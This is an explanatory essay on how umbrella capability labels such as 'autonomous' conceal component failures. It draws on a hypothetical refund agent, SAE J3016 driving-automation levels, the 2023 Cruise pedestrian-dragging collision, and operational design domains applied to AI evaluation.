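# How umbrella capability labels conceal component failures in AI deployment decisions

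## What a capability label claims and what it leaves out

An umbrella label is one word that covers several distinct abilities. Common examples in artificial intelligence are "autonomous", "agentic" and "reasoning". Companies sell products under these words, researchers put them in the names of tests, and lawmakers write rules around them. A system can have some of the abilities that a label covers and lack others. This matters most in a deployment decision, when someone chooses whether to release, buy or rely on a system for a particular use. A person who relies on the label to decide may not notice that one of the abilities fails.

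Suppose that a firm selling clothes online wants to automate its refunds. A vendor offers it an "autonomous agent": software built around a language model that reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and pays money back without an employee approving each payment. To do the job, the agent needs at least five abilities:

1. understanding the request, including which order and which item the customer means;
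2. checking identity, so that the money goes to the person who paid;
3. applying policy, that is, deciding whether the firm's rules allow a refund;
4. computing the amount;
5. passing on cases outside its remit to an employee.

Each of these is a component: an ability that the label covers and that the firm could test separately.

A single message can require all five. A customer writes that one of the two jackets she ordered arrived torn, and she asks for the refund on a new card because she has closed her old account. The request is easy to understand, but a thief with access to her email would write much the same thing, so the agent has to check her identity. The jackets cost $100 and $60, and a 20 percent voucher brought the total down to $128. If the voucher still applies, the firm owes her $80 for the torn $100 jacket. If the firm's rules cancel a voucher when the customer keeps less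 than a minimum amount, she owes the full $60 for the other jacket and the refund is $68. An agent could calculate correctly and still refund the wrong amount because it chose the wrong rule. If she also mentions in passing that the broken zip cut her son's hand, a person should take over.

The failures also differ in how much harm they do and how soon anyone notices them. A misread request usually takes one more message to fix, because the customer complains. A lax identity check can let a thief collect money, and because the thief won't report the error, it may go unnoticed for longer.

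### What the buyer still has to ask

The firm can infer from the word "autonomous" that the software acts with less human involvement than a chatbot that only drafts replies. It can't infer much else, including which functions the agent performs. The vendor could call its software autonomous whether it does all five jobs or leaves identity to the firm's login page and the amount to an old billing program.

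Part of the confusion comes from treating the model and the system as the same thing. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The firm is buying the system, which is the model plus its tools, permissions, surrounding software and human supervision. The same model might get refund amounts wrong when it works them out in prose and right when it passes the numbers to a calculator. A $50 limit on payments would not improve the model's ability to spot a thief, but it would change how much the firm loses when the model misses one.

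In October 2025, more than 40 experts met at the Brookings Institution to discuss how to evaluate AI agents, and they had the same difficulty with the word "agentic". In their account of the meeting, *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue that focusing too much on whether a system counts as agentic distracts from more tractable questions, such as what it can do and how it can fail. They prefer to describe systems along several dimensions, including autonomy, learning capacity and goal-directedness. This improves on a yes-or-no label, but the refund case suggests that "autonomy" also needs to be broken down into parts.

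The firm also doesn't know under what conditions the agent works. The vendor may have tried it on single-item orders, in English, with honest customers. In the week after Christmas, the agent will also have to handle gift receipts, split payments and dishonest claims. A capability is something a system can do, at least under favourable conditions, whereas reliability is how consistently the system does it over repeated attempts and in ordinary use. One successful demonstration can establish a capability, but a refund desk needs reliability. Tabassi and colleagues compare the state of agents to the Wright brothers' era of flight, with impressive demonstrations under controlled conditions but much less of the dependability that sustained use requires.

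A buyer also cannot safely infer the conditions from which tasks look hard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged". In February 2026 those systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet they struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Specific weaknesses like these go out of date quickly, but the general point, that a system can do hard tasks and still fail at easy ones, will hold for longer. This is a problem for the firm because its staff will tend to assume that software able to explain consumer law can also detect that it has opened the wrong order.

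The label also leaves out what people still do. As vendors use the word, an agent can be "autonomous" whether an employee approves every payment above a limit, reads a sample of its conversations each week, or hears about problems only when customers complain. These are very different jobs, and they affect how to interpret the vendor's figures. If an employee reviewed each doubtful identity check during the trial, some of the successes were due to her, and the firm won't get those unless it hires someone to do the same. If the agent passes cases on, someone also has to be available to receive them, including at night. Engineers who work on automated driving have a standard vocabulary for this division of labour between person and machine, which is one reason to look at their field first.

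### From a test score to a word

Vendors and researchers often cite a benchmark to justify a label. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a benchmark as a standardized suite for evaluating performance, with curated datasets, specific tasks and success metrics set beforehand. Here, "evaluation suite" means a collection of tests run together, though some writers use the term for a single benchmark.

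The claims a benchmark score can support depend on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it names. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers test for things, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. For the refund agent, the phenomenon might be "handling refunds autonomously", the task might be 500 written requests, and the metric might be the share of requests for which the agent's final decision matches the answer key.

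Now suppose that in all 500 requests the customer is who she says she is. The agent could score 96 percent without ever checking anyone's identity. The score may still be an excellent guide to how the agent applies policy, but it doesn't measure identity checks, and the firm can't tell this from the test's title. Psychologists call this construct underrepresentation, which means that a test leaves out a relevant part of what it is supposed to measure.

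Running the refund test again wouldn't help, because it could return 96 percent every time and still provide no information about theft. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for AI evaluations to rest on an explicit theory of capability, separates a measurement's validity from its reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results when repeated. Reliability in this sense is different from the reliability of the agent.

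Going from "scored 96 percent on these requests" to "handles refunds autonomously" therefore requires a further premise, which *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls the transferability assumption. It holds that performance on a benchmark justifies a conclusion about the broader capability. The paper warns that people stop noticing the assumption, treat the score as sufficient evidence and then optimize systems for the benchmark's version of the ability. That worry seems right, but it doesn't make the inference illegitimate. As *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out, no one can test a system on every possible input, so every evaluation extrapolates from a sample. The firm can usefully ask whether anyone has written the extrapolation down and checked it.

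Readers then extrapolate further. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, observes that people understand a word like "reasoning" as they would if it described a person, and so infer a whole set of related abilities. Fluent language encourages this. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that we ordinarily take language as an expression of someone's beliefs and understanding, so a machine that talks can lead people to attribute capacities to it beyond what the evidence supports. A human clerk who wrote courteous, exact replies about voucher rules would probably also pause over a request to pay a new card, but someone has to test whether the agent would.

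### Jingles, mnemonics and suitcases

This complaint dates back to at least 1904, when the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the mistake of treating two things as the same because they share a name, which psychologists now call the jingle fallacy. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces the error to a vague connection between a theory and how researchers test it. The paper also discusses the jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley described in 1927 and which is the mistake of treating one thing as two because it has two names.

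Jingles are easy to find in psychology. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* reports that one database holds 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire" and 15 called "job satisfaction scale". Tests that share a name may still measure the same thing, so one has to check how they behave. *The jingle fallacy in comprehension tests for reading* did this for two widely used tests of "reading comprehension". In two of its studies, people's scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.21 and 0.15, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that the tests shared about 4 percent and 2 percent of their variation. The participants were average to very skilled readers, and correlations tend to shrink when a study leaves out weaker readers, so the two tests may agree more closely among readers in general. Even so, a school that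 swapped one test for the other could pick out quite different children.

Thorndike's version adds a way to check the suspicion, which is to give both tests to the same people, or the same AI systems, and see whether the results agree. Psychologists have used this check less than one might expect. *Beyond redundancy* notes that they have worried more about jangles than jingles, partly because their standard statistical tools are good at finding redundancy. The firm faces the jingle risk as soon as a second vendor offers an "autonomous" refund agent with a score from the vendor's own test.

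In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) complained that programmers misled themselves with "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL that they gave to parts of their code and then took as evidence of what the code did. He suggested giving the routine a meaningless name, like G0034, and seeing whether the programmers could still convince themselves or anyone else that it implemented some part of understanding. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a web page on the phrase, takes the passage containing this suggestion from a 2021 paper by Melanie Mitchell.

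The exercise works just as well on a sales brochure. If the firm replaces "autonomous refund agent" with "G0034", what remains may be a statement that G0034 reached the right decision on 96 percent of 500 requests from honest customers, which the firm could use. McDermott also points out that the programmer who names his routine UNDERSTAND isn't trying to cheat a customer and is the first person misled by the name.

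In *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase* (1998), Marvin Minsky called words such as "consciousness", "learning" and "memory" suitcases, because people pack a jumble of ideas about the mind into them. He guessed that "consciousness" covers perhaps 40 or 50 different mechanisms. In his view, using one word for them is harmful because it makes them look like a single thing with no structure, so people stop trying to analyze it. Thorndike's fallacy involves two things that share a name, whereas a suitcase word can describe a single system whose parts differ and interact. This makes Minsky's idea the closest match for the refund agent.

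His image of a word that holds many mechanisms doesn't show where to stop unpacking, though. Understanding a request could be split further into reading the message, finding the order and noticing what the customer left out. The list of five stops at abilities that the firm could test separately and would respond to differently if the result were bad, for example by requiring a login, adding a calculator or keeping a person on the job. No deep theory supports the list, and another firm with other options might draw the lines elsewhere.

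### Why people use the labels anyway

Umbrella labels have practical uses, even if they are sometimes sloppy or promotional. They save time. A manager with twenty products to look at can't begin by reading twenty sets of component tests, and "autonomous" at least separates software that acts from software that only suggests. Labels also allow comparison, since nobody can rank or even list products without some word for what kind of product they are. Lawmakers need them because a statute has to cover systems that don't exist yet, whose components no one can list. Bengio and colleagues organize their whole report for governments around "general-purpose AI", a very broad label, and it is hard to see how they could have done without one.

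Freiesleben defends capability words for language models on similar grounds. He argues that these words are useful because they help people describe, predict and evaluate what the models do, whether or not "reasoning" is a real attribute inside a model. Prediction is the important part of that defence. Broad ability words predict fairly well for humans because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do better than most on others. One word therefore gives a good deal of information about abilities that nobody has tested.

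The usefulness of a single capability label depends on how often an AI system's components succeed or fail together. If agents that read requests well nearly always check identity well too, "autonomous" is a serviceable summary and the firm can skip most of the component tests. If they don't, it remains to be shown that the difference is worth acting on and that splitting one claim into several improves decisions. Five tests cost more than one, and a buyer in a hurry may misread the results. An agent can also pass all five and still fail where two components interact.

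## What "autonomous" covers in automated driving

Engineers who work on automated driving had to decide whether to use the word "autonomous" years before anyone sold an AI refund agent, and their main reference document avoids it. That document is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries. It is the source of the familiar Levels 0 to 5. The first edition appeared in January 2014, and the April 2021 edition is still current. ISO's technically equivalent *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has the status "to be revised", and DIN, the German standards body, lists a replacement that has been in preparation since August 2023.

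### Four functions and six levels

J3016 starts by defining the "dynamic driving task" as what a driver does from moment to moment in traffic, such as steering, braking, watching the road and signalling. The task excludes choosing the destination and when to leave.

Two functions make up most of this task. One is sustained control of steering and speed. The other is detecting objects and events, such as a cyclist or a red light, and responding to them. J3016 then adds two functions for when normal driving can't go on. Fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. The last function is reaching a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The levels depend on who performs each function:

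| Level | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding | Fallback | Reaching a safe stop | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | driver | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | driver and system | driver | driver | driver | limited |
| 2, partial | system | driver | driver | driver | limited |
| 3, conditional | system | system | person on standby | person on standby | limited |
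| 4, high | system | system | system | system | limited |
| 5, full | system | system | system | system | unlimited |

At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, as adaptive cruise control does when it keeps a set distance from the car in front. At Level 2 it controls both, but it recognizes only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and step in when needed.

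The largest change for the person comes at Level 3, where the system also takes over monitoring the road. The person may stop supervising but has to take over when the system issues a request, or when part of the vehicle obviously fails, such as a tyre. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 nobody has to respond, so someone in the driver's seat could be asleep when the motorway ends. Level 5 removes the limit on conditions, so the system can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

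A level applies to a feature, not to a whole car. The same car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking, and it operates at the level of whichever feature is in use. A buyer who asks for "a Level 3 car" therefore hasn't specified when the car should operate at Level 3.

The scale also doesn't distinguish some ways a car and a person can share the work of driving. A car whose only driver-assistance feature is automatic emergency braking monitors the road while a person steers, but SAE counts it as Level 0 because a brief intervention doesn't change who is driving. That makes sense for the committee's purpose, but a buyer who compared two Level 0 cars by level alone would miss a feature that might save a life.

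### Why the committee dropped the word

In Section 7 of J3016, the committee lists "autonomous" among the terms it rejects because they are imprecise or because people often apply them to systems that do only part of the driving. Robotics researchers had used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently, but casual use broadened it to mean the same as "automated". Some people now reserve it for Level 5, others apply it at every level, and some US states have defined it in law as roughly Level 3 and above. The word also obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside help, such as important data received over a network. The committee adds that autonomy means self-governance in law, and that no driving system is autonomous in that sense because even the most advanced obeys its users' commands.

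"Self-driving" is similarly ambiguous. People use it to mean that no driver is present, that nobody on board is performing the driving task, or that a system is performing any part of that task, which would include adaptive cruise control.

This is another case of the jingle fallacy, in which one name is used for several things. The committee replaced the word with a number and a set of defined roles, which is close to McDermott's advice to call a routine G0034. It was less careful with "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the term means only a stable stop, and that the risk need not be objectively minimal. An engineer who reads it as "safe" has been misled by a wishful mnemonic, the kind of term the document was supposed to remove.

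### What a level certifies

Under section 8.2, manufacturers assign levels without measuring them because, according to the committee, no one can specify a complete set of tests that would conclusively establish a feature's level. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and which role it leaves to the user. Poor performance doesn't automatically change it. A Level 5 feature that encounters a road it can't handle remains Level 5, and a person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still officially on standby. A prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even if a test driver supervises every trip.

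J3016 imposes no requirements and makes no judgement about how well a system performs. Under J3016, a higher level doesn't mean a better or more sophisticated system. Airport shuttles on fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

A level therefore defines the user's role but does not certify performance. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi can learn from the number that she won't have to take the wheel, but not how often the taxi brakes too late. Performance requirements must be set separately. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that China released a mandatory national safety standard for these systems in August 2026.

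Section 8.5 separates three functions that the label "autonomous" combines: normal driving, fallback, and reaching a minimal risk condition. A note to the definition of fallback adds that a system that can do the driving task can't necessarily do the fallback. For example, a Level 3 system might drive well in a traffic jam but be unable to get around a crash scene, so it hands over to the person on standby.

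Fallback can also be completed without stopping. The person who takes over at the crash scene, for example, may drive on. A Level 4 system completes its fallback by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, and J3016 allows it either to stop in its lane or to pull over first. The manufacturer has to choose between these, and a 2023 collision in San Francisco showed how much the choice can matter.

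### The Cruise collision

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), was crossing an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian had walked into the crosswalk ahead against the signal and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her in front of the taxi, and fled. The taxi struck her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

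Cruise (2024) later gave California's utilities regulator the results of an investigation: a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two documents into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, the documents contain enough detail to examine each of the taxi's functions separately.

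This was a Level 4 vehicle under J3016's definitions. It had nobody on board, no remote operator supervised it continuously, and its own software was responsible for bringing it to a stop.

The software performed some tasks well and others poorly before the car hit the pedestrian. Investigators found no fault in its control of steering and speed, and it had tracked her for more than half a minute. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software was predicting paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that they might collide. It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. It braked because it detected that something was occupying the road ahead, but only a quarter of a second before the car hit her, which cut the car's speed from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour.

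Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided her. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. Koopman, using Exponent's figures, finds that braking as soon as she entered the taxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have prevented any contact. His conclusion seems better supported for a machine because it rests on a calculated stopping distance, although few human drivers could react that fast.

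The software's actions after the impact are less open to dispute. It correctly detected the collision and used tracking data from the moments just before to work out where the car had been hit. The laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it was programmed to respond more mildly to a side impact, by stopping in the outermost lane.

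The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software treated the position as unacceptable. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, began to move again about a twentieth of a second later, and reached 7.7 miles per hour. A camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never classified them as part of a person.

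Two other functions worked. Her body's resistance made the wheels turn at different rates, and the software that monitors for malfunctions detected the mismatch and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The remote link also worked, connecting operators in Arizona within five seconds. They could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over.

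This was partly a failure to recognize pedestrians, but Exponent found that the on-and-off classification of the pedestrian did not contribute to the second movement, because after a collision the software treats every object that isn't a vehicle as a person. The errors that did contribute were about where she was and where the lane ended. A manufacturer could have improved its score on a pedestrian recognition test without preventing the dragging.

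The case doesn't fit section 8.5 perfectly. Under J3016, a fallback starts when the system fails or leaves its design conditions, and Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the car. So although J3016 has a name for the function that failed, on a strict reading a collision that leaves the car in working order doesn't trigger it. Cruise had nonetheless designed the pullover to reach a minimal risk condition. The car had also stopped before it moved again, and under J3016 a stop in its own lane could have counted as the minimal risk condition.

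Cruise's driving record couldn't have exposed the weakness because, by the company's account, this was the first pedestrian injury involving one of its cars in more than five million miles. Those miles provide some evidence about ordinary driving, but no earlier example of how the software would respond to an injured person under the car.

### What happened to the permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. According to Cruise, part of the department's reasoning was that the company had failed to disclose the second movement at a meeting the morning after the collision. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before that day's meetings with officials. Cruise's staff had planned to play the full video and rely on it to show the dragging, but a poor internet connection probably kept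 some officials from seeing it clearly, and staff did not point out the dragging to the state and federal regulators they met. Employees said they discussed it fully that day with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments. The company's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed their car for the first impact. Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators.

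Cruise's account of the first impact was broadly true, since a human driver had hit the pedestrian first. But the company let the public take this account as complete, even though the function that failed was used later, when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian. The video it showed journalists left out the dragging.

The recall was far more specific. NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, records that on November 7 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles because, after certain collisions, it could make a vehicle try to pull over when it should stay where it was. An engineer can fix that fault and test the result. Neither the suspension nor the recall changed the taxi's level, which under section 8.2 was Level 4 before, during and after the collision.

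### The case against a single scale

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, objected to single scales long before this. In the 1970s, Thomas Sheridan helped devise a well-known ten-step scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In 2000, he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed a more detailed model in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. An air traffic system might gather and display data automatically but leave the choice of action to the controller.

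The Cruise taxi was automatic at all four stages, and the error arose at the second. Its cameras captured images of the pedestrian's legs, but its analysis was wrong about where she was. The car chose to pull over because of that analysis, then carried out the manoeuvre much as its software had planned. Designers who considered each stage separately could have kept sensing and action automatic after a collision and left the decision to a person. Koopman similarly recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance before it moves again. The operators would have needed only a few seconds to connect. A stationary taxi blocks traffic, however, and he suspects that criticism of earlier hold-ups may have pushed Cruise towards moving quickly.

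J3016 permits both designs at Level 4. One of its examples is a vehicle that stops for an object in its lane and drives on after a remote assistant identifies the object as an empty bag. So a Level 4 car may or may not wait for a human judgement after a crash, which was the difference that mattered for this pedestrian.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, made a broader criticism in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, recommending that the department stop using levels of autonomy. One of its reasons was that a system can be at several levels at the same time, because some of its functions are delegated to the computer while others need a person. The board also thought that levels draw attention to the computer, when the focus should be on how the computer and its operator share the work.

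This criticism applies only partly to SAE's levels, because each level is assigned to a single feature and the committee based the levels on how work is divided between person and machine. But J3016 also supports the critics, because the committee acknowledges that it combined two independent questions, who performs a function and under what conditions, into one set of levels "for simplicity". It adds that an accurate description of most features must state both the level and the operational design domain.

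The best defence of the levels is that they were meant to define the driver's role, not to describe capability. The first purpose listed in J3016 is to clarify the role of the human driver, if there is one. A person travelling at 60 miles per hour needs a single answer about whether she may look away, and four separate ratings would not give it clearly. The committee forbids fractions such as "Level 2.5" for the same reason, since they would leave her unsure whether she had to watch the road.

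The history of SAE J3016 mostly supports this reply. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort that began with common technical terms and expanded to recognize human roles. According to *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), the most important change in the 2021 edition was clearer language on the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, where the person's duty to respond ends.

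This reply works for people inside the car but is weaker for everyone else. From Level 4 upwards, the user has no driving role while the system is engaged, so the number conveys little except that the car is driving itself. A regulator deciding whether to allow such a car on the street needs to know how well it does each part of the driving, and so does a pedestrian, who has no role in the scheme. J3016 leaves this open by design, so anyone who treats the number as a measure of how well the car drives is misreading it.

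*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts SAE's levels to computer systems that act on their own, but cautions that the levels can't be transferred mechanically. It replaces road conditions with the domain in which a policy is valid, and a safe stop with a rollback to a stable state. Rollback is the difficult substitution for the refund agent, because the firm can cancel a pending payment but can't return to an earlier state once a thief has withdrawn the money.

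## Operational design domains and the conditions a claim covers

J3016's other main tool, the operational design domain (ODD), may be more useful to the refund firm than the levels are. According to SAE International, the design conditions in an ODD can include weather, location, time of day, and whether certain kinds of road or traffic are present. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle drives only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. In another, a feature drives only on motorways, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks.

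Each feature has a single ODD, which may contain many conditions, and the feature works as designed only while all of them hold. If the traffic speeds up, the motorway feature is outside its domain even if the sun is shining and the lane markings are fresh. Nobody has claimed that the feature works outside its domain, but it won't necessarily crash there, because manufacturers sometimes draw an ODD more narrowly than the technology requires, for instance to limit their commercial risk.

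### How engineers write one

J3016 gives little detail about which conditions to list. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification from the British standards body BSI, sorts them under three headings. "Scenery" covers fixed features such as road types, lane widths and junctions. "Environmental conditions" covers weather, light and data connections, and "dynamic elements" covers other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. ISO's later international standard, *Road Vehicles* (2023), uses the same headings. BSI withdrew the 2020 text in March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), which helps manufacturers apply the ISO standard.

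Many of the conditions are defined numerically. In Khastgir's suggested scale, rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour and heavy from 7.6 to 50. Anyone who sets a rainfall limit also has to state the period and area over which rain is measured, because rainfall can vary within seconds and over tens of metres.

Conditions can also depend on each other. For example, a system might be allowed to drive at 70 miles per hour on dry roads but only 40 in rain. A checklist with one row per condition has no obvious place for this, so Khastgir also gives examples in structured sentences. These sentences can leave out limits that the checklist includes. For a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the checklist allowed only shallow snow and standing water, but the sentences allowed both without mentioning depth. A tester who had only the sentences could have driven through a deep puddle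 and thought the vehicle was inside its domain.

One of Khastgir's rules would be useful well beyond roads. An author who uses a broad term in an ODD must comply with everything listed under it, even if the ODD doesn't mention the details. A manufacturer that writes "roundabouts" without qualification has claimed mini, double and large ones, with and without traffic lights. A broader term would therefore require more evidence under this rule, whereas a vendor can usually say "autonomous" and leave the buyer to guess which abilities the label covers.

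ISO also distinguishes the ODD from the "target operational domain", the conditions the system will actually encounter. It accepts that no practical ODD will cover all of these conditions, so designers need a fallback for when the system leaves its ODD. The refund vendor's ODD might be single-item orders, in English, from honest customers, but the firm's target domain includes the week after Christmas, when many requests may fall outside those limits.

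### Noticing the edge

A system with an operational design domain needs three abilities: doing the task while the domain's conditions hold, noticing when one stops holding, and then responding safely. It can be excellent at the task and poor at noticing that it has left the domain.

Suppose an automated shuttle has a rain limit of 10 millimetres an hour. Its engineers run 1,000 trips in lighter rain, and all of them succeed. Unknown to them, the rain sensor is stuck at 4. The fault doesn't affect these trips and wouldn't affect more trips in the same weather, but the shuttle will keep driving through a downpour. Trips inside the domain can reveal false alarms, when the shuttle stops for no reason, but a shuttle that never stops would produce none. The engineers have to test it in heavy rain, or at least feed it a heavy-rain reading. ISO therefore recommends test scenarios both inside and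 outside the domain, and uses the ODD to identify scenarios at its boundary.

The boundary of a domain isn't always a measurable threshold. SAE describes a Level 3 motorway feature that needs visible lane lines. It steers by its digital map and the vehicle ahead when the lines disappear briefly, and prompts the person to take over if they are missing for longer. The short gap doesn't necessarily count as leaving the domain, because SAE leaves it to the system to determine when a change in conditions calls for fallback. This is reasonable, because it avoids a handover at every patch of worn paint, but it makes the boundary depend partly on the tested system's own assessment of conditions. If the software overestimates its map's reliability, the car will keep driving and the log will show no departure from the domain.

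A system can also detect a problem correctly and still respond badly, as the Cruise taxi did when it detected the collision and then pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. In an SAE example, a feature for traffic jams detects that the jam has cleared, which takes it outside its domain, and prompts the person to drive. If the person doesn't respond, the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. Whether that is safe depends on how fast the traffic behind is moving.

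Khastgir requires the system to monitor its ODD conditions while it drives, but both Khastgir and ISO exclude the monitoring requirements from their scope. A manufacturer could therefore follow either document and have no figures for how often its system fails to detect that it has left its ODD. The shuttle example shows what a test can miss, but neither document reports how often real vehicles fail in this way.

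### Extending the idea to other AI systems

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed ODDs for AI in general. Khlaaf objects that most audits examine a model's general properties without specifying where people will use it. A general-purpose model such as GPT-3 or Bard has so many possible uses that nobody could assess the risks of them all. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a "generic" vehicle.

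Her taxonomy has five categories:

- application or domain, with 17 examples, including law, human health and journalism;
- users and agents, including end users, the people whose data a model uses, and nine possible roles for a "human in the loop";
- vector, meaning the part of the system through which harm could arise or spread, such as training data, source code or a user interface;
- protected characteristics, such as age, disability and race;
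- assets, such as data, computing power, money and staff.

Assessors go through all five for each hazard. For a skin-cancer classifier trained on too few images of darker skin, they would record human health as the application, training data as the vector and race as the protected characteristic, with missed cancers as a possible effect.

This looks like a good way to find hazards, but it resembles a driving ODD less than the name suggests. Most of the categories describe who could be harmed, or by what means. None has a threshold comparable to 10 millimetres of rain an hour, so assessors could fill in every field and still not know whether a particular request falls inside the domain. Khlaaf encourages organizations to add finer categories, though.

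Hollek, Zargham and Kumar (2026) come closer to a testable boundary in *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology*. Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that answers the public's questions during a measles outbreak. Before testing, the evaluators write down that the users are not medical staff and that diagnosis and other diseases are out of scope. They turn part of that scope into a test in which the chatbot must decline questions about other diseases, and an expert marks each response as a pass, a fail or impossible to determine. The test checks whether the chatbot recognizes a question outside its scope and responds properly.

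They also report coverage (the share of criteria tested) separately from the results, and give more weight to criteria where failure would do more harm. Suppose asking about vaccination status has a weight of 3 and declining to address other diseases has a weight of 1. An evaluator who tests only the refusals and finds that they all pass would report a pass rate of 100 percent and coverage of 1 ÷ (3 + 1), or 25 percent.

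### How often each condition occurs

A list of conditions leaves out how common each one is, which affects measured accuracy. The technical report *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that recognizes 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent, even though neither made a mistake or went outside the domain. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so accuracy on a representative sample of the country's cats and dogs would be 90.7 percent.

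Wiesbrock's solution begins with an ontology, a structured description of the things that can occur and their properties, which divides the domain into classes. Each class has a probability. For example, if three-sevenths of the animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, black dogs make up one-seventh of the total. A railway has too many combinations of track, signals and weather to do this by hand, so the modeller enters only the overall frequency of each property and the main dependencies, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm then calculates the class probabilities. Testers can draw new cases in those proportions or reweight existing results to match them.

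The model also helps to determine when to stop testing. In the simplest version, the number of randomly drawn cases, n, must satisfy

n ≥ (z / d)² × p̂

where p̂ is the measured failure rate, d is the acceptable margin of error and z depends on the desired confidence (1.96 for 95 percent). If the refund agent fails on about 1 percent of requests and the firm wants to know the rate to within half a percentage point, it needs (1.96 / 0.005)² × 0.01, or about 1,537 requests.

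But if one request in 500 comes from a thief, that sample will contain only about three thieves. The firm would have a good estimate of the overall failure rate but almost no information about identity checks. Wiesbrock's method allows for this by letting a tester restrict the model to one subgroup and hold the system to the full standard there. His example is people on railway tracks, where an acceptable average could hide a much higher failure rate for people with dark skin. The refund firm would need a separate sample of attempted thefts, and thieves can change their methods once they learn what works.

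Wiesbrock developed the model for trains and image recognition, not for agents that handle language. Because the model assigns probabilities only to situations inside the domain, it should improve estimates of how well a system does its task there, but it doesn't measure whether the system detects when it has left the domain.

### What leaving the domain does to a guarantee

*Position*, a May 2026 paper by Bensalem, Dong and their co-authors, sets out formally why that matters for agents built on language models. (It is unrelated to the 2025 paper on measurement whose title starts with the same word.) It uses assume-guarantee contracts, which state that if an assumption holds, the system will have a certain property with a stated probability. If the assumption is false, the contract guarantees nothing. One assumption is that the agent is inside its ODD, so acting outside the ODD voids every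 later guarantee that depends on that assumption, however capable the agent is.

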